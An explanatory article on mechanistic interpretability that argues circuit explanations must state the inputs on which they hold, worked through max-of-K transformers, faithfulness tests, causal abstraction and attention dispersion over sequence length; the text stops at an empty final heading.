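# Stating the Input Domain on Which a Reverse-Engineered Circuit Is Valid

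## Circuits, attention heads and the max-of-K example

Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining the computations inside them. Its explanations often describe a procedure, such as one part of a language model finding the previous occurrence of a word and another part copying whatever came after it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Source code shows the conditions under which each line runs, but an explanation such as "the network attends to the largest number and copies it" doesn't include the conditions under which it is true. It may well hold for short sequences but not long ones, or for large numbers but not small ones.

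A claim's domain is the set of inputs, or the probability distribution over inputs, to which it is meant to apply. Working out a domain exactly requires a network small enough to reverse-engineer completely. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K input numbers. In their main experiments K is 4, so a correct model given 12, 50, 7 and 31 outputs 50.

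### From tokens to logits

The max-of-K models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are words and pieces of words, while in the max-of-K models they are the 64 integers from 0 to 63. The architecture doesn't encode that token 50 is larger than token 49, so the model must learn anything it represents about numerical order during training.

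The first step turns tokens into vectors. A table $E$, the embedding, holds one row of learned numbers for each token (32 numbers in these models), and a second table $P$ holds one row for each position in the sequence. The vector at position $j$ is the sum of the two rows:

$$h_j = E_{t_j} + P_j$$

where $t_j$ is the token at that position. Each later layer reads these vectors and adds its own output to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately. The max-of-K models have one attention layer, with one attention head, and no MLP.

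At the end, an unembedding matrix $U$ converts the vector at the last position into 64 scores, called logits, one for each possible output. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer. The answer comes from the last position only, so the token there has its own name, the query token.

One more ingredient is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

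$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. The ratio of two weights grows exponentially with the gap between their scores: a gap of 1 makes one weight about 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times the other. Language models apply softmax to their logits to get probabilities, and attention heads apply it to attention scores.

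### Three paths through one head

An attention head has four learned matrices, $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ (query, key, value and output). To weight each position, the head multiplies the vector at the last position, $h_q$, by $Q$ and the vector at position $j$, $h_j$, by $K$. It then takes the dot product of the results and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the head's dimension, here 32, to get the attention score $s_j$. Softmax turns the four scores into four attention weights $a_j$. "Attending to" a token just means giving it a large weight. The head then passes each $h_j$ through $V$ and $O$, averages the results using the weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at the last position.

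Multiplying out by $U$ gives the whole model in one line:

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j a_j \,(h_j V O U) \;+\; h_q U$$

Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of expanding a transformer into end-to-end paths, and Gross and colleagues use it to split the max-of-K models into three pieces.

| Piece | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK circuit | $s_j = h_q Q K^\top h_j^\top / \sqrt{d}$ | one attention score for each position |
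| OV circuit | $h_j V O U$ | the effect on all 64 logits of attending to position $j$ |
| Direct path | $h_q U$ | the query token's effect on the logits when it bypasses the head |

If we set positions aside, each piece becomes a 64-by-64 table of numbers. The QK table has a row for each query token and a column for each token it might attend to. The OV table has a row for each attended token and a column for each output.

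Elhage and colleagues defend studying the tables separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This holds for a max-of-K model because softmax is the only nonlinear step between its tokens and logits, and freezing the attention weights fixes the output of softmax.

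### Testing a proposed circuit

In "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word "circuit" refers to a product of matrices. More broadly, a circuit is a part of a network that a researcher holds responsible for some behaviour, together with an account of the procedure it carries out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the part itself as a subgraph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the flow of information between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), uses a more practical definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Reverse-engineering a circuit means finding the subgraph and explaining what each piece computes.

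In a tiny model a researcher can read much of this off the weights. In a larger one the main evidence comes from interventions. Ablation replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a randomly drawn input. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary for it. Activation patching is more targeted and takes three runs. The researcher records the model's internal activity on a clean input and on a corrupted input that lacks the feature of interest, then repeats one of the runs with a single component's activity taken from the other. Putting corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

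Tests like these measure faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit or explanation matches the model on stated inputs and by a stated measure. In a common version, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for such tests, the result depends on the kind of ablation, and changing it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

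The choice of inputs matters at least as much. In one task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts in each pair contain the same variable name, although the name differs from pair to pair. Swapping activations within a pair therefore replaces one copy of the name with an identical one, so patching misses the part of the circuit that carries the name to the final token. Ablation with averages over many prompts catches it. Anyone who wants to know where a circuit holds should also look at results on individual inputs, because a good overall faithfulness score can hide failures on some of them, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out.

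### The procedure in the max-of-K weights

A max-of-K model has 8,320 learned numbers and $64^4$, or 16,777,216, possible input sequences. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four positions because that was the longest length at which they could feasibly run the model on every input. They trained each model on 384,000 sequences drawn uniformly at random, under 2.5% of the possible ones, and repeated the training with 151 random seeds. Each run took less than an hour on a single processor. The models' mean accuracy over all inputs is 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 between models, and the average model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong.

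Gross and colleagues wanted to prove minimum accuracies for these models, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) credits them with the first application of such compact proofs to mechanistic interpretability. The proofs required an explanation of how the models work. The team developed one by inspecting a single model, then checked it by computing the same summary statistics for all 151.

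They first separated the effect of tokens from the effect of positions by adding the average position vector to the token embedding and treating what remained of each position vector as the positional part. The positional contribution to the attention scores is small, averaging 0.31. When they set it to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This ablation covers the whole input distribution and supports the view that the order of the four numbers has almost no effect on where the head attends.

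The token part of the QK circuit has a strikingly simple structure. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of patterns, each of them one column of numbers multiplied by one row, with a singular value that measures its strength. For the QK table the strongest pattern has a singular value of about 7,800 and the runner-up about 13. To a good approximation, then, the score for query token $q$ and attended token $k$ is a single product:

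$$s(q,k) \approx c \cdot u_q \cdot v_k$$

where $c$ is a constant. The query-side numbers $u_q$ are nearly all the same, about 1/8. The key-side numbers $v_k$ rise steadily with $k$. So the score depends on how large the attended token is and hardly at all on the query token, though some query tokens do produce a somewhat sharper focus on large numbers than others. On average the score rises by 1.236 each time the attended token goes up by 1. After softmax, that gives a token about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times the weight of the token one below it.

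The OV circuit copies the attended token. In row 50 of its table, the entry in column 50 is the amount by which attending to a 50 raises the logit for 50. Off-diagonal entries are on average 21.68 below the diagonal entry in their row. Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions of copying for language models and found none fully robust, since a matrix can qualify as copying by its eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. For max-of-K, a natural strict test is whether the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. Nearly all tokens pass this test, and the exceptions are a handful of the smallest.

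The remaining path is the direct path, whose entries have an average size of about 2.5. In the model that the team examined closely, it mainly pushes the output mildly towards large numbers, whatever the query token is. This makes sense because large numbers are more often the maximum. Overall, the model attends to the largest token, copies it, and ignores the rest.

### One input by hand

In the sequence [12, 50, 7, 31], the query token is 31 because it comes last. If the attention score rises by exactly 1.236 per unit of token value, the attention weights depend only on how far each token is below the maximum, 50.

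| Token | Distance below 50 | Score relative to that of 50 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | −47.0 | about 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | almost exactly 1 |
| 7 | 43 | −53.1 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 31 | 19 | −23.5 | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The attention margin for this input is 23.5, the gap between 50 and its nearest competitor. This is wide enough that the head's output is almost exactly row 50 of the OV table. That row puts the logit for 50 about 21.7 above the average of the other 63 logits. The direct path then adds the row for the query token, 31. Its entries are typically around 2.5 in size, so it might lower the logit for 50 by 2.5 and raise another logit by 2.5, which would narrow the logit gap by 5. The logit for 50 stays well ahead, so the model outputs 50.

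However, every number in that calculation is an average. The slope of 1.236 and the gap of 21.7 are averaged over tokens and models, so a particular rival could be much closer. The input is also easy. If the 31 were a 49, the same slope would leave the 50 with only about 77% of the attention, and nearly all the rest would go to the 49 and push the logits towards the wrong answer. Whether the model still output 50 would then depend on entries of the OV table that the averages don't show. The description "It attends to the largest token and copies it" is the same for both sequences and for the roughly 13,000 on which a typical model fails, because it doesn't state which inputs it is true for.

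## What a statement of domain has to specify

A description such as "the head attends to the largest token and copies it" can't be true or false until a researcher specifies the model, the inputs, whether the claim covers every input or only a share of them, what is compared with what, which outputs count, how much error is acceptable, and what happens to the parts of the network outside the circuit. Changing any one of these can make a true claim false.

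### The seven items

Networks with the same architecture and training data can end up with different weights, so the claim has to name a checkpoint or a population of checkpoints. Gross and colleagues found that the OV circuit of a max-of-4 model passes the strict copying test (the diagonal entry is the largest in its row) for every token above a threshold that averages 6.6 across models, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The claim "the head copies every token from 7 upwards" therefore holds for a checkpoint whose threshold is 6 but not for one whose threshold is 8.

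In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to compute the truth value of "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. They then used interchange interventions to test whether a feature in the middle of the network carried the final answer. This form of activation patching copies the feature's value from one input to another and checks whether the output changes as it would if the answer had been copied. The feature passed about 78% of the time. When they grouped the inputs by which pairs passed, one group consisted mostly of inputs on which "A and B" is false. The answer on those inputs is C, so a feature that tracks only C can pass the test without carrying the whole answer. The claim that the feature carries the answer therefore holds within that group but fails when other inputs are mixed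 in.

Whether a claim covers every input or only a share of them is just as important. A max-of-4 model with the average accuracy of 0.9992 outputs the maximum on at least 99.9% of sequences, but not on all of them.

A statement of domain has to specify whether researchers are comparing a circuit with the model, a circuit with a reference program, or the model with the task. Zeroing the positional part of the attention scores slightly raised the mean accuracy of the max-of-4 models, so the simplified models must give different answers from the originals on some sequences. A reference program that returns the true maximum disagrees with a model whenever the model makes a mistake.

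A statement of domain also has to specify which outputs count. Suppose that deleting the direct path lowered the leading logit from 20 to 18 and left every other logit near zero. The model's answer would stay the same, so a claim about answers would still hold, but a claim about logits would not.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the first block of a small transformer with a human-readable equivalent, which changed the final answer on about 4.2% of inputs. The replacement is acceptable at a tolerance of 5% but not at 1%.

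Finally, the statement has to specify the values given to everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for information about position. Replacing that connection's activity with its activity on another input changes nothing, because the positional information is the same in every input, while replacing it with zeros destroys that information. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the second ablation but not the first, and both verdicts are correct. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the metric.

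*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) explicitly treats interventions as a second distribution alongside the inputs. A test that swaps each internal variable with probability 0.1 measures fidelity under mild disturbance. Raising the probability to 0.5 makes the disturbance much more severe and changes the claim, even though the network, the circuit and the inputs stay the same.

### Two logical forms

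Many circuit claims take one of two forms. A universal claim states that the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ agree on every input in a set $X$:

$$\text{for all } x \in X,\quad C(x) = M(x)$$

An average claim sets a minimum $b$ for an expected score over a distribution $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,x)\sim D}\,[\,f(l, M(x))\,] \;\ge\; b$$

Here $l$ is the correct answer for input $x$, and $f$ is a scoring function. If $f$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues state their theorems in this form.

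The universal claim doesn't imply the average one. Suppose a broken max-of-4 model outputs 0 on every input, and the proposed circuit is "always output 0". The circuit agrees with the model on all 16,777,216 sequences, but the model is right only on [0, 0, 0, 0], so its accuracy is about 0.00000006.

The average claim doesn't imply the universal one either. A typical max-of-4 model satisfies the average claim for $b = 0.999$, yet its output differs from that of the circuit "return the maximum" on thousands of sequences. The average claim also doesn't involve a circuit, so a lookup table with the same answers would satisfy it too.

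Extra assumptions can connect the two. If $D$ gives probability only to inputs in $X$, the circuit matches the model throughout $X$, and the circuit has accuracy $b$, then the model also has accuracy $b$. If the circuit differs from the model on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs and is wrong on a share $\delta$, the model is wrong on at most $\varepsilon + \delta$. Inferring a match from an average score requires a score that measures agreement between circuit and model instead of correctness. An average of exactly 1 then means agreement on every input that has any probability. On the uniform max-of-4 domain, an average above $1 - 1/16{,}777{,}216$ is enough, since a single disagreement would lower the average to that value.

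The two forms also call for different evidence. Random sampling can support an average claim. Under the standard bound that Asiaee uses, 18,445 random tests are enough to estimate an average score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, provided the number of tests is fixed in advance. The same sample cannot establish a universal claim, because the untested inputs may include a counterexample. Searching deliberately for counterexamples is a good way to refute a universal claim, but it biases an estimate of the average. Asiaee therefore reweights each result by how likely the intervention was under the original distribution, so an evaluator can concentrate on suspected failures without changing the claim.

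### Agreement on one set, disagreement outside it

A claim about every input in a small set can be true of several incompatible circuits at once. This can be tested on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output logit, trained to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one input is 1). The network is small enough for a computer to try every subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep.

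Several subcircuits give the right answer on all four ideal inputs: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Some pairs keep different neurons, and neither subcircuit in the pair is part of the other. Picking the smallest doesn't single one out, because two have the same number of connections in different arrangements. They also produce different logits, but this difference doesn't show when their outputs are compared only as 0s and 1s.

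Widening the domain reveals differences between the subcircuits, but none is best overall. Once the inputs include random noise, every subcircuit sometimes disagrees with the full network. In a version of the network trained with almost no noise, one subcircuit performs better on noisy inputs, while another performs better on inputs scaled up, for example from (0,1) to (0,10). Which subcircuit counts as the network's XOR circuit therefore depends on the inputs it is supposed to cover.

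These comparisons cover only outputs. Other tests intervene inside the network, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind them. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others. A simple causal model is a valid abstraction of a network if there is a translation between their variables such that setting a variable in the simple model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network and translating the result.

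The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that validity in this sense depends on the inputs. Its "network" has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A middle variable $X_3$ copies $X_1$, the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, and $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The simple model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. Suppose the translation makes an obvious mistake and matches $Y_1$ with the irrelevant input $X_2$, while matching $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$.

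If the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), the abstraction passes and the mistake goes undetected. With no intervention, every variable equals the input value in both models. On (0,0), setting $Y_2$ to 1 in the chain gives $Y_1 = 0$, $Y_2 = 1$, $Y_3 = 1$, and setting $X_3$ to 1 in the network gives the same values after translation. On (1,0), however, the network outputs 1, while the chain, which starts from $X_2 = 0$, predicts 0.

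One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any finite set of inputs on which an abstraction is valid, one can build another network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one additional input. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but insisted that the abstraction also gets the mechanism wrong on the inputs where it passes. Another reply was that narrow explanations are legitimate if they state their conditions, here $x_1 = x_2$. The author answered that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good one.

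The commenter's construction is correct, but it works just as well against the right translation, which matches $Y_1$ with $X_1$. It is a good reason to state a domain, but it doesn't help choose between the two translations. Telling them apart requires changing $X_1$ while holding $X_2$ fixed, which the condition $x_1 = x_2$ rules out. The condition makes "the output equals $X_2$" a correct prediction, but it doesn't support the claim that "$X_2$ causes the output", which has to be tested on a wider set of inputs or interventions.

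In Max-of-4, "copy the last token" and "copy the largest token" give the same answer on every ascending sequence. A researcher who tested only ascending sequences could state that condition and predict the outputs perfectly, yet be wrong about what determines where the head attends. Testing sequences in other orders would reveal the error, as would inspecting the QK table, where the score rises with the size of the token.

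The problem gets worse when the translation is flexible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises the worry that a variable found by supervised search may exist only on the narrow range of inputs used in the search, and that more powerful search tools can more easily overfit in this way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers the extreme case, where the translation can be any function, and proves that under certain assumptions any algorithm is then an "input-restricted" abstraction of any deep network. One assumption is that no layer loses information about the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm itself. A claim about internal variables therefore has to limit the translation as well as the inputs.

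### Four axioms for a valid interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues turn these requirements into a checklist. They divide the network into consecutive components and the human-readable program into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha$ translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and $\gamma$ translates symbols back into activations. For a distribution $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the interpretation is valid if each of four equalities holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every stage.

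| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state after running from the start, and the network's translated state at the same stage |
| Component equivalence | The result of one program step applied to the network's translated state, and the network's next state, translated |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output before and after the program replaces everything up to that stage |
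| Component replaceability | The network's final output before and after the program replaces a single component |

Checking each component separately isn't enough, because small errors can compound. Ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could together be wrong on 10%. Checking only the final output isn't enough either, because the program may reach the right answer through different intermediate states.

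Their main test case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "this or that" and up to five variables. According to their interpretation, the first block groups the tokens into clauses, and the second block tries different assignments.

The axioms are sensitive to what counts as equal. If "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" count as the same clause, the first block matches its interpretation on every test formula, and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00004. Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which stays above zero on a finite sample even when there are no mismatches. If the order within a clause has to match too, $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.849. They argue that order can be ignored because the second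 block's behaviour hardly depends on it. That is reasonable, but the argument is part of the claim, so readers need to see it.

The second block has 34 neurons that respond to particular assignments, and the team described them in two ways. Decision trees failed to match the neurons' states on up to 18.2% of formulas, and a simpler description, in which each neuron responds to any assignment on a list, failed on up to 30.9%. But when the descriptions replaced the network up to that stage, the decision trees changed the final answer on up to 1.3% of formulas and the simpler description on only 0.3%. Which description is better therefore depends on whether it has to match the neurons' states or the final answer.

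All four axioms are claims about average agreement, so an interpretation can satisfy them and still fail on individual inputs. The translation problem also applies to them. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a network that computes $1/x$ at an intermediate step and an interpretation that has $x$ there instead, with the same final output. The axioms can distinguish the two if translations must be linear, but not if any translation is allowed.

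### A filled-in statement for max-of-4

Published circuit claims often omit the same few details. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The best-known circuit is the one GPT-2 small is supposed to use to complete sentences with the right person's name. In the original test, it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name, but other reasonable methods give scores above 100% or below 0%. Even with the method fixed, scores vary widely from prompt to prompt. Asiaee criticises the habit of reporting a single score without its statistical uncertainty, and Li and colleagues point out that a single score doesn't show where the explanation fails.

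The table gives a complete statement of the claim that a max-of-4 model finds the maximum. The last column marks what these critics find missing elsewhere.

| Item | Max-of-4 statement | Often missing from published claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One checkpoint, from one of the 151 training seeds | |
| Inputs | All $64^4$ sequences of exactly four integers from 0 to 63, repeats allowed, each equally likely | Which inputs the explanation fails on |
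| Every input or a share | A share: expected accuracy of at least $b$ | How much results vary between inputs |
| Comparison | The model's answer with the true maximum | |
| Outputs | The token with the highest logit at the last position | |
| Tolerance | An error rate of at most $1 - b$; for a model of average accuracy, $b$ can be as high as 0.9992 | Statistical uncertainty, if the score comes from a sample |
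| Parts outside the circuit | None replaced, since the claim is about the whole model | The replacement values, as part of the claim |

A claim about the attend-and-copy circuit alone would need a different last row. That row might specify zero for the positional part of the attention scores, as in the ablation experiment, or worst-case values, as in the proofs by Gross and colleagues. The claim would also need a different comparison, between the circuit's answer and the model's. Either way, the inputs row excludes sequences of five numbers, and these models have no position vector for a fifth number.

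## Sequence length and attention margins

The filled-in statement for max-of-4 covers sequences of exactly four numbers, partly because the model has no fifth position vector. Length also matters because a longer sequence divides attention among more tokens, so a margin wide enough to pick out one token among four may be too narrow to pick out one among a thousand. A claim about where a head attends therefore has to bound the sequence length and the attention margin together.

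### How much margin each length needs

Suppose the right token has attention score $s_*$ and leads each of its $n-1$ competitors by at least $m$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_*}$ expresses its weight in terms of the leads alone:

$$a_* = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq *} e^{-(s_*-s_j)}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-m}}$$

Each term in the sum is at most $e^{-m}$, which gives the minimum on the right. The weight equals that minimum when every other token's score is exactly $m$ lower. A margin of 5 guarantees 98% of the attention among 4 tokens, but only 13% among 1,000.

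To guarantee a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, the margin has to satisfy

$$m \;\ge\; \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term depends only on the length, and the second only on how much attention the claim demands.

| Tokens in the sequence | Margin for 50% | Margin for 90% | Margin for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 3.30 | 5.69 |
| 16 | 2.71 | 4.91 | 7.30 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 9.10 | 11.50 |
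| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.01 | 18.41 |

The required margin grows slowly, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in competing tokens. It grows without limit, so any fixed margin is sufficient only up to some maximum sequence length. A margin of 5 guarantees half the attention only for sequences of up to 149 tokens.

This is a worst case, since it puts every competitor level in second place. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give the competitors independent random scores instead and find the same logarithmic growth. In their version, the right token's score has to be about

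$$\ln n + \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{X}] + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to hold a share $p$ of the attention, where $X$ is the score of a random competitor. The middle term depends on how much the competitors vary as well as on their average. If their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2, the right token needs an extra lead of 2 over the average, because a few competitors will score well by chance.

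### An idealised max-of-K head

The published averages for the max-of-4 models allow a worked example. In this example, a head's attention score rises by exactly 1.236 per unit of token value at any sequence length. The example assumes symmetric copying, meaning that attending to a number raises that number's logit by a fixed amount and affects all other logits equally. It also ignores positions and the direct path. Under these assumptions, the head outputs the number that receives the most total attention across all copies of that number.

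The hardest sequences for this head contain the maximum once and fill every other place with the same number, $g$ below it. Each copy of the smaller number gets $e^{-1.236g}$ times the weight of the maximum, and there are $n-1$ copies. The answer is right only when

$$n-1 < e^{1.236\,g}$$

| Gap $g$ | Margin | Weight on the maximum, length 4 | Weight on the maximum, length 20 | Longest sequence answered correctly |
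|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 53% | 15% | 4 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 80% | 38% | 12 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 93% | 68% | 41 |
| 4 | 4.94 | 98% | 88% | 141 |

On [50, 49, 49, 49], the head outputs 50. Adding a fourth 49 makes the 49s together outweigh the 50, and the output becomes 49.

These limits are calculated from published averages, and nobody has measured them in a trained model. The slope has a standard deviation of 0.056 across models, and a change of that size moves the limit for $g=3$ from 41 to 35 or 49. The direct path matters more, because the average copying gap is 21.68 logits and on [50, 49, 49, 49] the head puts 50 ahead of 49 by only about 1.5. If the direct path favoured 49 by 5 logits, the head would have to put more than 61.5% of its attention on the maximum for the model to answer correctly, and the limits for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 would fall to 3, 8 and 26. A real max-of-4 model cannot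 run on the longer sequences, and Gross and colleagues trained separate models for inputs of 5, 10 and 20 numbers.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the hardest sequences, even at length 4. Only 252 of the 16,777,216 possible inputs consist of a maximum and three copies of the number just below it. A typical model makes about 13,000 errors, so it could fail on all 252 and still have an accuracy of 0.9992.

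The idealised head fails because of repetition as well as length. If a sequence contains each number from 0 to 63 once, the weights shrink by a factor of 3.44 at each step down from 63. The maximum gets about 71% of the attention and the answer is right, even though this sequence has 64 numbers and the head already fails on five, when they are one 50 and four 49s. In general, if the maximum appears $N_0$ times and the number $g$ below it appears $N_g$ times, the head is right exactly when

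$$N_g < N_0\, e^{1.236\,g} \quad \text{for every } g \ge 1$$

This condition describes the head's whole domain. A limit on length and gap, such as "at most 12 numbers, with nothing within 1 of the maximum", is easier to state and check, but it excludes many sequences on which the head's output is correct.

### Bounded scores force attention to spread

A network could in principle keep up with longer inputs if its margins grew with them. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that ordinary transformers cannot do this indefinitely. If all attention scores lie between two constants a distance $\delta$ apart, every weight $a_k$ satisfies

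$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \;\le\; a_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

The upper limit on an attention weight is the largest possible numerator divided by $n$ copies of the smallest possible term. The lower limit is the smallest possible numerator divided by $n$ copies of the largest possible term. Since $\delta$ is fixed, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$, an effect called dispersion.

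Their main theorem shows that the scores are bounded in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a closed, bounded region, and continuous layers map such a region to another one. Attention averages vectors, so its outputs stay within the region its inputs span. The queries, the keys and their dot products therefore stay within fixed limits at every sequence length. The theorem assumes continuous layers and a fixed softmax temperature above zero. (The temperature divides every score before softmax, and lower values sharpen the attention.) The theorem also assumes that heads attend over the whole sequence, so it doesn't apply to a head that looks only at a fixed number of nearby tokens.

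Dispersion causes wrong answers on sequences like the hardest ones for the idealised head. Veličković and colleagues compare a sequence of one large token and many copies of a smaller one with a sequence containing only the smaller token. When the sequences are long enough, the large token's attention weight falls below numerical precision, and a one-head model computes the same output for both. Their maxima differ, so at least one answer is wrong. A direct path doesn't help if both sequences end in the same token. The claim "finds the maximum at any length" is therefore false for models of this kind, however they are trained.

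The theorem is much less informative about the length at which errors begin. In the idealised max-of-K head, scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 78, so the upper limit on a single weight drops below 1 only after about $7 \times 10^{33}$ tokens. Yet the head fails at length 5 when the gap is 1. A useful length limit has to come from the margin, which concerns the competitors actually present, rather than from the spread $\delta$, which covers the whole vocabulary.

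In language models, the average spread is small enough to limit the weight on any one token. Veličković and colleagues ran two versions of Gemma, a family of language models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across heads in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. No token can lead another by more than the spread, so the margin formula with $m = 5.69$ caps the weight on any one of 4,000 tokens at about 7%. But heads differ a great deal, and the widest spread in the smaller model, 14.78, would allow a weight of 99.8%.

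They also trained a small network to report the class label of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels. The network had one attention head, with MLPs before and after it, and was trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
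| 64 | 94.3% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Plots of the attention weights show that attention focuses sharply on the correct item at the training sizes and spreads almost evenly at the largest sizes.

Dispersion is probably not the only cause of the decline. When priorities are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the highest and the second highest is $1/(n+1)$, or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384, so larger sets have smaller margins as well as more competitors. Some errors also occur because the right item doesn't get the highest score. Sharpening attention cannot fix these errors and can make them worse. When Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature for inputs with diffuse attention, accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384.

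### When dilution leaves the answer intact

A small attention weight does no harm if the tokens that receive the rest of the attention contribute nothing that affects the answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) study a task where this is possible in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Each sequence consists of instructions to write, read or ignore, each followed by a 0 or a 1. After a "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the most recent "write".

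Suppose the value matrix $V$ maps everything connected with "ignore" to zero. A thousand ignored tokens may take 99% of the attention, but the head's output still points in the direction set by the writes, at a hundredth of the strength. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can restore the strength. Liu and colleagues conclude that dilution need not affect the final prediction, however long the sequence becomes, as long as the number of writes stays bounded.

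Experiments by Liu and colleagues show why a statement of domain should include the mix of tokens. They trained transformers on sequences of 512 symbols in which 80% of the freely chosen instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sequences of the same length in which that share was 98% or 10%. The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds of sequence, while a small recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward, made none in any of 100 training runs. Liu and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause of the errors on the 10% sequences, which contain many more writes than the training data. Dilution cannot easily explain the errors on the 98% sequences, where writes are rare.

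They also found trained models that gave a wrong token more attention than the right one and still answered correctly. The right token's vector was larger after $V$, so it contributed more to the output despite its smaller weight. Whether a right answer requires a positive attention margin therefore depends on the OV circuit.

In Max-of-K, the head cannot safely ignore any tokens in this way, because every number is a possible answer and the head copies whatever it attends to. Repetition of the maximum can keep the answer correct instead. A random sequence of a million integers from 0 to 63 contains each one about 15,600 times. In the idealised head, attention is so dispersed that no single token gets even 0.01% of it, but the copies of 63 together get about 71%, so the head answers 63. The head therefore stays correct on very long uniformly random inputs, but the claim that it is correct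 on all inputs already fails at length 5.

### Attention with a margin that doesn't depend on length

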